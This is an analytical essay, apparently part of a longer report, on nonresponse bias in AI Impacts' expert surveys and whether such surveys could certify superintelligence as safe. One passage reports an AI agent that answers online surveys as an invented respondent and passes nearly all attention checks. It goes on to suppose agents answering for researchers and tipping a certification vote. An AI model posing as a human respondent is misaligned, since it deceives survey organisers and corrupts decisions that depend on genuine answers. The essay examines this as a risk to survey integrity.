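AI Impacts answers criticism of its 15 percent response rate by saying the rate is broadly typical or high for such a survey. It mainly cites Hamilton (2003), who found a median rate of 26 percent across 199 surveys and an expected rate of around 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

According to the reference list in the paper by Grace and colleagues, this analysis was a white paper, subtitled as guidance for industry, on the website of SuperSurvey, which sold online survey software. The numbers could still be right, but the company had an interest in what customers thought about online surveys. The figures are also more than twenty years old, from a time when people received far fewer survey requests. A typical rate for a company polling its customers in 2003 is also an odd benchmark for scientists in 2023.

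The preprint by Grace and colleagues has a better comparison, a 2009 survey of life scientists about biosecurity with a response rate of 15.7 percent. Scientists are busy, and 15 percent may well be normal for them. This is a fair defence against the charge that AI Impacts was sloppy. It doesn't help with certification, because the views of the 85 percent who didn't answer are still unknown, however common such low response rates are.

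### What raised the rate

ESPAI's organisers have tried most of the standard methods, and the evidence is clearest for reminders. According to AI Impacts, trial invitations in 2022 got a response rate of 8 to 9 percent, and the rate reached about 17 percent after several reminders. So about half of the final sample had not answered the first email.

Each reminder probably achieves less than the one before. If 8.5 percent of the people who had not yet replied answered each mailing, an invitation and two reminders would produce a 23 percent response rate (1 − 0.915³). The actual rate was lower, presumably because the people most willing to reply had already done so. In 2023 the team sent four reminders in a week to most of the list and five to the pilot groups, so it had little room to send more.

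It also announced the survey in advance, five days before most invitations went out. Everyone got the announcement, so nobody can tell whether it made a difference.

Grace and colleagues tested only one method, payment, against a comparison group. In a pilot in October 2023, they offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. They say the group offered payment had "substantially higher response rates", but their account of the pilot doesn't give the two figures. Four days after the pilot began, they were inviting the rest of the list with the reward, and they extended the offer to the unpaid group as well.

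A pilot like this can show that payment raises the response rate, but it is too small to show whether payment brings in people with different opinions. Each group had about 1,000 addresses. If 10 percent of the unpaid group and 20 percent of the paid group had replied, that would have given 100 and 200 answers, and a difference in views of less than about 12 percentage points could not have been distinguished from chance.

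The reward was also not equally attractive everywhere. The payment service refused to pay some participants, and in some countries the only option was a donation. A treaty survey that needed comparable answers from the United States and China would have to solve this problem.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. AI Impacts describes paying some 2,000 people $50 each, about $100,000 in total, for a survey that takes about 15 minutes. A government could easily afford ten times as much per person. AI Impacts also suggests offering some people much more than $50 to see what difference it makes.

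### Why different invitations draw different people

The 2022 trials also varied the sponsor. Grace sent some invitations without logos and others with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the response rates were all similar. The rates differed more when she changed the listed affiliations. Oxford alone did especially well and Oxford together with its Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly, which she attributed to noise. She acknowledges that she sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and was trying to raise the response rate rather than run an experiment.

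Even a careful experiment with this result would not show whether the same kinds of researchers were responding. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo encourages researchers who worry about AI and irritates those who don't, the response rate could stay at 8 percent while the mix of respondents changed.

In *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000), Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning explain people's decisions to take part in a survey by the features of the request, such as its topic, sponsor, length and payment. Each feature has a leverage, which is how strongly it pulls a given person towards taking part or pushes them away, and a salience, which is how prominent the invitation makes it. A feature with strong leverage has no effect on someone who doesn't notice it. Roughly, people take part if the sum of leverage times salience across all the features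 is positive.

The three tested the idea with a mail survey of people whose community involvement they had already measured. A small payment raised participation, but much less among the most involved, since they tended to reply without it. Payment therefore brings in people whom the topic alone would not have attracted, which is usually what an organiser wants.

A vague invitation reduces the effect of a topic's salience on who responds. ESPAI's 2023 email described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so researchers with strong feelings about extinction, in either direction, would have had little reason to let those feelings decide whether they answered.

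In an invented example, the 10,000 researchers from the first section know that the survey result could end the ban. Of these, 6,400 think superintelligence will be safe and 3,600 do not, and knowing the stakes makes those who think it safe more eager to answer.

| Invitation | Replies among the 6,400 | Replies among the 3,600 | Response rate | Agreement in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
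| Vague | 15% | 15% | 15.0% | 64.0% |
| Announces the stakes | 25% | 15% | 21.4% | 74.8% |
| Announces the stakes and pays well | 35% | 25% | 31.4% | 71.3% |

Announcing the stakes raises the response rate by 6 points but adds almost 11 points to the error. Paying well raises both groups' response rates by 10 points and removes about a third of the error. If the ban's supporters were the group more willing to answer, the errors would be just as large in the opposite direction. Which researchers are actually more willing to answer ESPAI is a separate question. Either way, a treaty that only required a high response rate would favor the second invitation over the first.

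### A survey that cannot hide its topic

AI Impacts relies most on its vague invitation to limit nonresponse bias, and it has some evidence that few people leave because of the topic once they learn it. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey in 2023, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions without answering, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end.

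About 15,200 people with working addresses never opened the survey. Nearly all the nonresponse occurred at the invitation email, which did not reveal the topic.

In a certification survey, researchers would know the topic before the email arrived. The law or treaty would have to name the survey, newspapers would report the date, and companies and campaigners would tell researchers what was at stake even if the invitation didn't. Hiding the stakes would also be wrong, since people ought to know when their answers could change the law. ESPAI's respondents decide whether to continue after opening the survey, when they have already put in some effort. In a certification survey, researchers would make that decision when they saw the email, which they could delete in a second. ESPAI's low dropout rate therefore gives little reassurance that they would respond.

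Publicity might help. People vote in referendums at much higher rates than they answer polls, and a researcher who ignores a survey about AI timelines might make time for one that decides what she is allowed to work on. If 70 percent of the researchers who think superintelligence will be safe replied, and 60 percent of the others, the survey would show 67.5 percent agreement. That is only 3.5 points too high, although the gap between the two groups' reply rates is still 10 points. I think this is the most hopeful possibility for certification, but it depends on very high turnout. At reply rates of 20 or 30 percent, the same gap would distort the result far more.

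Organisers could also try to separate the decision to take part from the certification question. They could recruit a random sample of researchers into a standing panel, ask them about many subjects over several years, and ask the certification question only when a government requested it. Researchers who joined to answer questions about conference reviewing and job prospects would not have joined because of the ban, so the panel would have some of the benefit of a vague invitation. That benefit would not last long if everyone knew what the panel was for. Panel members could still skip the certification round, but the organisers would know a good deal about those who did.

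ESPAI's practice of giving each question to a random subset of respondents is less useful here. A campaigner can't be sure he will get the question he wants to influence, but he loses nothing by taking part.

### Checking that a person answered

Raising the response rate helps only if the extra answers come from the researchers on the list. ESPAI sends each person a private link, which stops outsiders from flooding the survey but does not establish who clicked. A link can reach the wrong person, as happened with some invitations in 2024, and that person may well fill in the form.

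Some answers may come from an AI rather than a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in PNAS in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented respondent. It passed 99.8 percent of about 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that organisers use to catch bots and careless people, and each completed survey cost about five cents. Trying to detect such answers afterwards is therefore unpromising.

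When survey links are private, automated answers are most likely to come from invited researchers who want the payment without doing the work. Most people who accept $50 for fifteen minutes will probably just answer the questions. An offer of $500 is much more tempting to people who have no interest in the subject or who received the email by mistake. Machine learning researchers are also especially likely to know how to have an AI agent complete the survey. A larger payment can therefore make the sample more representative by drawing in indifferent people, but it also attracts people who will have software answer for them.

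A fairly small number of such answers could change the result. Suppose again that 72 percent of 1,580 genuine respondents think superintelligence will be safe and that the threshold is 75 percent. The survey would pass if agents submitted another 190 answers and all of them were yes. This could happen without anyone intending it. If busy researchers used the same few AI models and those models tended to give a reassuring answer, the survey would partly measure the opinion that AI companies had trained into their products.

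Organisers can make it harder for anyone but the invited researcher to answer by requiring a login through an account tied to her publications, such as the one she uses to submit papers. This deals with mistaken invitations, but an AI agent can still answer through its owner's account. The stronger remedy is a short live interview, by video or at a conference, in which the researcher shows who she is and answers aloud. Interviewing 2,000 respondents for fifteen minutes each would take 500 hours, which a government could easily fund.

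Privacy is the harder problem. Grace and colleagues promised recipients that the results would be anonymous, and an employee of a frontier laboratory would want that promise even more if her answer could cost her employer billions. One body could check identities and hand out single-use codes, and another could collect the answers without learning whose code was whose. But an interviewer would know who gave each answer, and some researchers would refuse to take part for that reason.

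## Whether concerned or dismissive researchers are more likely to answer

Whether a low response rate distorts the result depends on why people don't respond. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer because they want to be heard. Researchers who think the worry is silly may refuse because they believe answering questions about human extinction would lend the subject credibility. Senior or overworked researchers may ignore the email regardless of their views.

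If concerned researchers were more likely to answer, or dismissive ones more likely to refuse, the survey would overstate concern in the field. Critics of ESPAI usually suspect this bias. Nonresponse from busy researchers distorts the results only if their views also differ, for example because they have spent longer in the field or work for companies.

### What organisers know about the people who stayed silent

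Survey organisers can't see what nonrespondents think, but they can use public information to check whether they differ from respondents in other ways. After the 2016 round, Katja Grace's team compared respondents with a random sample of nonrespondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. The team acknowledged that factors it had not measured could still cause bias. Baobao Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their 2019 survey, also using public information about people's careers.

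Grace and colleagues found bigger gaps in their 2023 comparison of random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They used public data to determine, as best they could, each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year and type of employer.

| Group | Reported participation | Implied response rate | How the group's answers differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | about 10% | Same 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment as academics |
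| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | about 10% | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the average rate | about 10% | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% of the average rate | about 13% | 10% median for extinction or similar disempowerment among those with a first degree from Asia, compared with 5% for North America and Europe |

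The published figures use two baselines, so the third column converts them to one scale. If a group is k times as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and 15 percent of everyone responds, its members respond at k / (0.15k + 0.85) times the average rate. For industry, k is 0.61, which gives 0.61 / 0.94, or 0.65 times the average rate, for a response rate of about 10 percent.

These figures fit the idea that busy people don't answer. Researchers with thousands of citations presumably get more email than doctoral students do, and $50 is worth less to someone on a company salary. In most published comparisons, the views of these groups differ little, if at all, from those of other respondents. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, close to the overall figure.

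Time in the field made more difference. The share was 54 percent among people who had spent at least five years in their current field, 51 percent after ten years and 48 percent after twenty. If veterans are also less likely to answer, ESPAI overstates concern, but probably only a little. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so there can't be many twenty-year veterans on the list. A bigger problem is that these figures include only veterans who answered the survey, and nobody knows whether the rest agree with them.

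The shortage of women affects the overall result even less. Women make up about 10 percent of the people on the list, so at the response rate in the table they would be about 7 percent of respondents. Even if women and men differed by 20 points on a yes-or-no question, the shortage would move the overall result by only 0.6 points. The shortage is also uncertain. If 10 percent of nonrespondents were women, then 6.6 percent of respondents were, and chance alone can produce a gap of about 3.5 points in samples of 589 and 369 people.

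Region has the largest effect, in the opposite direction from what the critics suspect. In one of the paper's regional comparisons, 624 of 1,609 respondents, or 39 percent, had done their undergraduate degree in Asia. If this group was 84 percent as likely to respond as the average, its true share is about 46 percent. These respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did, and their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was twice as high. With the right proportion of them, the survey would have reported somewhat more concern, as AI Impacts points out.

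### Why matching traits does not show matching opinions

These comparisons cover only traits. Organisers can weight the answers to correct for differences in traits, but they can't weight by an opinion they never recorded, so the respondents can match the people invited perfectly on traits and still give a large bias in opinion.

In the first section's example, 6,400 of 10,000 researchers think superintelligence will be safe, and the survey shows 80 percent agreement. Suppose half of the researchers work in industry and half in academia, and opinion is split the same way in both groups.

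| Sector | Think it will be safe | Of these, answer | Do not think so | Of these, answer | Agreement in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 3,200 | 800 | 1,800 | 200 | 80% |
| Academia | 3,200 | 800 | 1,800 | 200 | 80% |

Industry researchers make up exactly half of both the invited researchers and the respondents. An organiser who checked would find no difference in industry share between respondents and nonrespondents, but the survey result would still be 16 points too high. Checking more traits helps only to the extent that they predict opinion. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that most demographic factors had no statistically significant association with the answers they checked. This makes the shortage of industry researchers and highly cited authors less worrying, but it also means that an organiser can learn almost nothing from these traits about whether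 worried or dismissive people are missing.

A more direct test would use the many authors who must have received both the 2023 and the 2024 survey. If the 2023 respondents who gave a high probability of disaster were more likely to answer again in 2024 than those who gave a low one, that would be evidence that worry makes people answer. The organisers would need to link each person's 2023 answers to whether they responded in 2024, which they may not be able to do after promising to anonymise the results. The test would also miss people who have never answered. Organisers can reach some of them only by following up with nonrespondents to ask for their opinions, as Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did for their survey of 2012 and 2013.

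### What AI Impacts' defence rules out

In 2025, AI Impacts used its methods FAQ to answer critics of its finding that the median researcher gives at least a 5 percent chance to human extinction or something similar. It mainly argued that only "massive bias in who responds" could have produced this result, and that several facts make such a bias implausible.

Few respondents in 2023 dropped out (about 5 percent) or skipped questions. On average, 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90 percent answered the most-skipped one. AI Impacts works out the worst case for the extinction questions. If the people who dropped out were the least concerned 5 percent, and the least concerned 5 percent of those who remained then skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. That answer is 5 percent, the same as the reported median,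 so item nonresponse would not change the median even in this case.

AI Impacts also argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, more of those who met such questions unexpectedly would have quit partway through. That doesn't quite follow, because people who have already started a survey may put up with questions they would never have volunteered to answer.

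The 2022 round offers a partial check, because 27 percent of its respondents didn't finish, while nearly everyone finished in 2023. Among people who answered, the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, as one would expect if unworried people had been leaving the 2022 survey. But walkouts probably don't explain the drop. They should have the greatest effect on the direct question about extinction, which comes at the end of the survey, and its average hardly changed. The Grace and colleagues preprint gives 15.7 percent for 2022 and 16.2 percent for 2023. Opinion may instead have shifted in the months after ChatGPT came out.

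AI Impacts also argues that there are too few safety researchers to drive the result. It accepts that they are probably more likely to take part, since many know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it. A handful even wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But nearly all professional safety researchers would presumably be among the 10.3 percent of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines.

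This argument is good for a median but weaker for a share. If all of the 10.3 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them would lower the share who gave that answer from 38 to 31 percent. This assumption is extreme, since some safety researchers do belong in the sample, but certification depends on a share clearing a threshold, and a seven-point difference could decide whether it does.

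The 10.3 percent also leaves out people who have strong views but aren't specialists. The next answer down, "a lot", described someone who had thought enough about the topic to have their own views, and having views is enough to make a person want to answer or refuse.

The strongest part of the defence is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject gave a median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment of 5 percent, the same as respondents overall. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9 percent for those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". AI Impacts reasons that someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it. If so, the overall median would still be 5 percent without the people who answered out of concern about AI.

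This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people flooded the survey, but it doesn't address dismissive people who refuse. Researchers who think talk of extinction is science fiction have probably given it little thought for that reason. If they recognised the survey and deleted the email, they are missing from the low-thought group, which is left with people who didn't mind being asked, and its median is too high.

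The gap between 5 and 9 percent is also hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. When asked how good or bad the long-run impact would be, the people who had thought more gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes (15 percent, compared with 10), while both groups gave a median of 5 percent to extremely bad ones. A survey that attracts people interested in the subject will therefore include enthusiasts as well as worriers.

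### How much a stable median can prove

If people answered because they recognised AI Impacts, the results should have changed as it became better known. AI Impacts points out that in 2016, when it was extremely obscure, the response rate was higher than in 2023 and the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5 percent. In 2024, four respondents mentioned Katja Grace in their written comments, and two said they were familiar with her. She recognises only a very small fraction of the names.

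The median, however, is not very sensitive to changes in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, and in 2023 about a fifth of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 but less than 10 percent. Opinion can shift a good deal on either side of that cluster while the median stays at 5. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability respondents gave extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, but the median didn't change.

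Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey had a different organiser from ESPAI but went to much the same community, so the two can be roughly compared. Grace and colleagues report that its median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2 percent chance, compared with 5 percent in the ESPAI rounds before and after it. The gap could come from a different mix of respondents or from small differences in the questionnaire. A median of 2 percent would still not show that the field is confident, but the gap suggests that the ESPAI figure depends partly on who is asking, how they ask, or both.

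More invitees are also likely to recognize the survey in each new round. Grace and colleagues say that earlier rounds received substantial public attention and that many researchers have now taken the survey before. Their emails also link to past surveys, although AI Impacts notes that the linked pages don't put extinction first. The invitation is vague, but each round makes it a little easier to guess what the survey covers. There is no sign so far that this has skewed the results. The share of respondents who gave extinction or permanent loss of power at least a 10 percent chance was half in 2024, when more people must have known what to expect, and between 41 and 51 percent in 2023, depending on the wording.

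### What critics say and what decliners said

Critics argue that with a response rate of 15 percent, respondents could differ from nonrespondents in almost any way, and that there are ordinary reasons to expect them to differ. Respondents probably earn less, so $50 appeals to them more. They are probably younger and more academic, and they may have seen an earlier round and liked it. The 2023 comparison supports part of this, since industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to answer.

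Some critics add that the results don't match what they hear from colleagues in computer science, who seem much less concerned. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people choose their colleagues and friends, and someone who privately puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent may never mention it. Such a person can also be cheerful about AI most of the time, and 68 percent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

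Asking people why they declined could settle some of this, and AI Impacts tried it. In 2024 it included a link for quickly explaining why they didn't want to take the survey. It got 12 replies, while about 17,800 people on the list didn't respond. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

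So some refusers are dismissive, but 12 replies are too few to tell how many. Two out of 12 is 17 percent, and even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent. They weren't a random sample, since people with a grievance have more reason to reply than people who are busy. The other answers are ambiguous too. AI Impacts notes that someone who says "don't have time" might have found the time if the subject had worried them more.

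AI Impacts suggests that refusal over opinion might account for something like 10 percent of nonrespondents, though it thinks even this is unlikely, and says the effect on the results would be small. Since 85 percent of the list didn't respond, these refusers would be 8.5 percent of the whole list. If all of them consider the risk negligible and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance would fall from 58 to 53 percent, and the median would still be 5 percent. If refusers were instead 17 percent of nonrespondents, as the 12 replies imply, the share would be 49.6 percent and the median would be just below 5. AI Impacts is therefore right about its own figure, but not by a wide margin.

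### An audience that chose the subject

Self-selection can have a very large effect when people know the topic and choose to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (the Harvard study from the second section) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares wrote the study with Greg Kestin, who moderated the event. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50 percent and its average was 50.5 percent, compared with 5 percent and 16.2 percent among the researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round.

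About 180 people attended and 129 of them completed the first questionnaire, a response rate of 72 percent. That is nearly five times ESPAI's rate, and nobody would call the result a better guide to informed opinion, because the selection had taken place before anyone handed out a questionnaire. (The published comparison covers the 89 people who also completed the second one.)

Another question on the form shows the same thing. Before the talk, 93 percent of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording.

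Kestin and Soares warn against reading too much into these comparisons. They expect that the event's provocative title led to self-selection, and they note that only some attendees answered. Besides the different answer format and the two-year gap mentioned earlier, their question, unlike ESPAI's, asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates. The researchers are also a selected group. People who think AI is dangerous may avoid careers in building it, while an appreciation of the technical difficulties could raise researchers' estimates. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 5 and 50 percent each of these factors explains.

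Attendees in the study who had previously heard little about the arguments arrived with estimates similar to those of attendees who had heard a great deal. Only 16 people were at the low end of prior exposure, so this is tentative, but it suggests that either a hunch or long interest can draw people to a subject. In its defence, AI Impacts can treat respondents who had thought little about the risk as a neutral group because its invitation concealed the topic. If invitees know the topic, even those who have thought little about it may decide whether to answer based on their opinions.

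### Why the direction matters for certification

If 64 percent of researchers think superintelligence will be safe and the threshold is 75 percent, the ban should stay. Suppose that 10 percent of these researchers answer the survey, compared with 20 percent of the others. The survey then shows 47 percent agreement, which is too low, but the ban correctly stays. If the reply rates are reversed, the survey shows 78 percent and the ban wrongly ends.

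The criticism of ESPAI might seem to support certification by survey. If worried researchers do answer more often, as the critics say, a similar survey would understate agreement on safety, and any result above the threshold could be trusted. The survey could also miss a real consensus, but supporters of a ban would accept that risk. With true agreement at 80 percent and the same reply rates, it would show only 67 percent.

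The argument holds only if worried researchers also answer more often when the result has legal force, and there are good reasons to expect that they won't. In ESPAI, a worried researcher can hope to draw attention to a neglected danger, while a dismissive researcher has nothing to gain. Under a ban, worried researchers already have the policy they want. Those with the most to gain from answering are researchers who are confident of safety or whose work the law has stopped. Some may want the ban lifted without being confident of safety, and survey organizers can't distinguish their answers from sincere ones.

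If a survey's result decides the law, the side that refuses to answer could also change. The two people who objected in 2024 wanted to deny the survey influence, and not answering was a sensible way to do that, since critics can cite a low response rate. When the result decides the law, a person with the same views loses a vote by not answering. Meanwhile, some worried researchers may decide that nobody should settle a question of safety by poll and boycott the survey to avoid legitimising it, which would remove "no" answers from the result.

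Even the pattern among busy people might not hold in a certification survey. Industry researchers were among the least likely to answer in 2023, when their employers had no reason to care, but employers could give staff time to answer a certification survey. The near-identical medians for industry and academia are little assurance that more industry responses would leave the result unchanged, because they come from a question about the distant future. Answers could diverge once the question is whether the respondent's own project may go ahead.

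Worried researchers could still be more likely to answer. Many of them believe that a mistake would be fatal, which is a strong reason to fill in a fifteen-minute form, and campaign groups that fought for the ban would remind them to do so. The balance could also differ between groups, with confident people more likely to answer at companies and worried people at universities. The errors might then partly cancel in the total while the result for each group was wrong. Organisers who borrowed an estimate of nonresponse bias from ESPAI could therefore get even its sign wrong, in which case correcting for it would push the result further from the truth.

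## Calculating how far the missing answers could change the result

Organisers may not know whether worried or confident researchers are more likely to reply, but they can still calculate how much the two groups' response rates would have to differ to change the decision. Suppose they invite 2,000 researchers, drawn at random from a much longer list. Only 300 answer, the same 15 percent response rate as in ESPAI's 2023 round. Of those, 270 say that superintelligence will be safe, so the organisers report 90 percent agreement with a sampling margin of 3.4 points. If the treaty requires 75 percent, the survey seems to pass easily.

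### What the answers prove without any assumptions

If all 1,700 researchers who didn't answer think superintelligence will not be safe, true agreement is 270 out of 2,000, or 13.5 percent. If all of them think it will be safe, true agreement is 1,970 out of 2,000, or 98.5 percent. The distance between these worst-case bounds always equals the nonresponse rate, here 85 points. Inviting 20,000 people and getting 3,000 replies would give a range just as wide.

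The economist Charles Manski began developing a theory of such bounds in the late 1980s. He asks what range of numbers the data allow, whereas most statisticians look for assumptions that produce a single number. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that nonresponse usually makes it impossible to find the exact population figure without untestable assumptions about the missing answers, but that the bounds can be calculated without them.

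Without assumptions about how nonrespondents would have answered, a survey clears a 75 percent threshold only if its response rate multiplied by the agreement among respondents is at least 75 percent. With 90 percent agreement, the response rate has to be just over 83 percent. Even if every respondent agreed, it would have to be 75 percent, and no round of ESPAI has had a response rate above 21 percent.

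*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) does this calculation for a New York Times/Siena College poll of the 2024 US presidential race. The pollsters reached 1,532 voters, about 1.4 percent of those they tried to contact. Among voters who chose a candidate, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, and the usual margin of error would be 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the estimate becomes 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points. This estimate is the midpoint of the worst-case range, which minimizes the largest possible error, and the margin covers both random sampling error and the worst possible nonresponse bias. For the invented survey, the same formulas give 56 percent, plus or minus 42.5 points.

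Organisers can start from the full range of possible results and narrow it by stating what they assume about the 1,700 researchers who didn't answer. The full range is open to the objection that nobody believes all of them disagree. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were so often too conservative to be useful.

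| Assumption about the 1,700 who did not answer | True agreement | Certain to reach 75%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.5% to 98.5% | No |
| Between 50% and 90% of them agree | 56% to 90% | No |
| Their agreement is at most 20 points below the respondents', and no higher | 73% to 90% | No |
| Their agreement is at most 10 points below the respondents', and no higher | 81.5% to 90% | Yes |

The survey's conclusion is correct if at least 1,500 of the 2,000 researchers agree. Since 270 respondents do, the tipping point is agreement from 1,230 of the 1,700 nonrespondents (72 percent). The conclusion holds if the agreement rate among nonrespondents is no more than about 18 percentage points below the rate among respondents.

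The two sides of a dispute over a ban probably won't agree on whether an 18-point gap is plausible. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that conclusions resting on weak assumptions can win wide consensus, while strong assumptions may provoke sharp disagreement. He calls it "incredible certitude" when researchers report exact figures that depend on assumptions they can't defend. Announcing "90 percent, give or take 3.4" would be an example. It assumes that the researchers who didn't reply think like those who did, and a supporter of the ban has no reason to grant that.

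### Why a median needs more than half the answers

A certification survey might follow ESPAI and ask for probabilities. The treaty could then require that researchers' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe be below some limit.

Medians are hard to bound when few people answer. When 2,000 answers are ordered from lowest to highest, the median lies between the 1,000th and the 1,001st. If the 1,700 researchers who didn't respond would all have said 0 percent, the median is 0 percent, whatever the other 300 said. If they would all have said 100 percent, the median is 100 percent. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the general rule, which implies that a median has informative bounds on both sides only if more than half the people respond. At a 60 percent response rate, the true median could lie anywhere between the 17th and the 83rd percentile of the respondents'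 answers.

ESPAI's median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5 percent. AI Impacts' worst-case calculation for missing answers covered only respondents who dropped out partway or skipped the question. If the calculation also includes the authors who never started the survey, then without assumptions about how they would have answered, the true median could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

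In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues got answers to the question about extremely bad outcomes from 2,704 people, and 57.8 percent of them, or about 1,560, gave such outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so at least 8.5 percent of the 18,459 authors with working addresses hold that view. For the median of the whole list to be 5 percent or more, half the list has to hold it, which would require about 7,670 more people, or 49 percent of the 15,755 who didn't answer the question. The headline result therefore holds for the whole list if the people who didn't answer are up to 9 percentage points less likely than the respondents to give such outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and fails if the gap is larger. A larger gap is possible, but the people who didn't answer would have to be less worried than the respondents, as critics suspect.

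### When one side answers more readily

It is often easier to judge how much more willing one side was to reply than to guess the silent group's opinions directly. Call researchers who think superintelligence will be safe believers, and suppose that they answer k times as readily as everyone else. If a share s of respondents say "safe", the true share is

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

The formula is simplest in terms of odds. In the invented survey, nine respondents say "safe" for every one who doesn't. If people who would say "safe" were three times as likely to reply, the ratio among everyone invited would be three to one, or 75 percent "safe". The table shows the reply rates that would produce each result.

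| k | True agreement | Believers who reply | Others who reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 14.25% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 16.5% | 8.25% |
| 3 | 75% | 18% | 6% |
| 6 | 60% | 22.5% | 3.75% |
| 9 | 50% | 27% | 3% |

Every row produces the same 270 "safe" answers and 30 others, so nothing in the survey can show which row is true. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the share of people who hold an opinion equals the share who hold it and responded, divided by the probability that someone who holds it responds. In the row for k = 3, this gives 13.5 / 18 = 75 percent for believers and 1.5 / 6 = 25 percent for the others. The survey data provide only the numerators. The only available check is whether the shares add up to 100 percent, and they do in every row.

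The invented survey passes if k is below 3 and fails if k is above 3. Sampling error could lower that tipping point. If the sample overstated agreement by chance, and surveying everyone with the same response habits would have shown 86.6 percent, the tipping point is about 2.2. The tipping point rises quickly as agreement nears 100 percent. With 80 percent agreement in the survey, a k of 1.3 is enough to push true agreement below 75 percent, while with 95 percent agreement it takes a k of 6.3.

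In the example from the first section, where 25 percent of one side replied and 11 percent of the other, k was 2.25. In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the base rate, so a k of about 1.6 would be ordinary if opinion affected replies about as much as employment does. Campaigns could push k much higher. If two thirds of the doubters who would normally have replied joined a boycott, k would be 3. The effects of separate causes multiply, so k would also be 3 if an employer drive made believers 1.5 times as likely to reply and a boycott halved the replies from doubters.

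### Why thousands of answers can be worth seventy

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, found a formula that splits the error into three parts. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, writes it as

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of people whose answers the organisers have, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole group, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The correlation between answering and holding the opinion is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is close to zero if the people who answer are no different from those who don't.

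From this he derives an effective sample size, meaning the number of people in a perfect random sample, where everybody answers, that would be about as accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

If we treat the invited researchers as the whole group, f is 0.15. If ρ is 0.05, the result is 0.176 / 0.0025, or about 71. The number of people invited doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 replies from 20,000 invitations and 30,000 from 200,000 would both give about 71.

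In the invented survey, an unremarkable difference in reply rates, about 15.7 percent for believers and 10.6 percent for the others, would produce a correlation of 0.05. Even this small correlation would mean that true agreement was 86 percent instead of 90. With k at 3, the correlation is 0.15, and the 300 answers estimate agreement about as accurately as a random sample of eight would.

Small correlations matter because chance produces even smaller ones. If researchers decided at random whether to answer, the typical correlation would be about 1 divided by the square root of the number invited, which is 0.022 for 2,000 people and 0.007 for 20,000. A random sample gets more accurate as the group grows because its correlation shrinks, but a correlation caused by people's attitudes doesn't shrink. Meng's summary is "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In a survey, this means that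 organisers who get more replies report a narrower margin of error around the wrong number.

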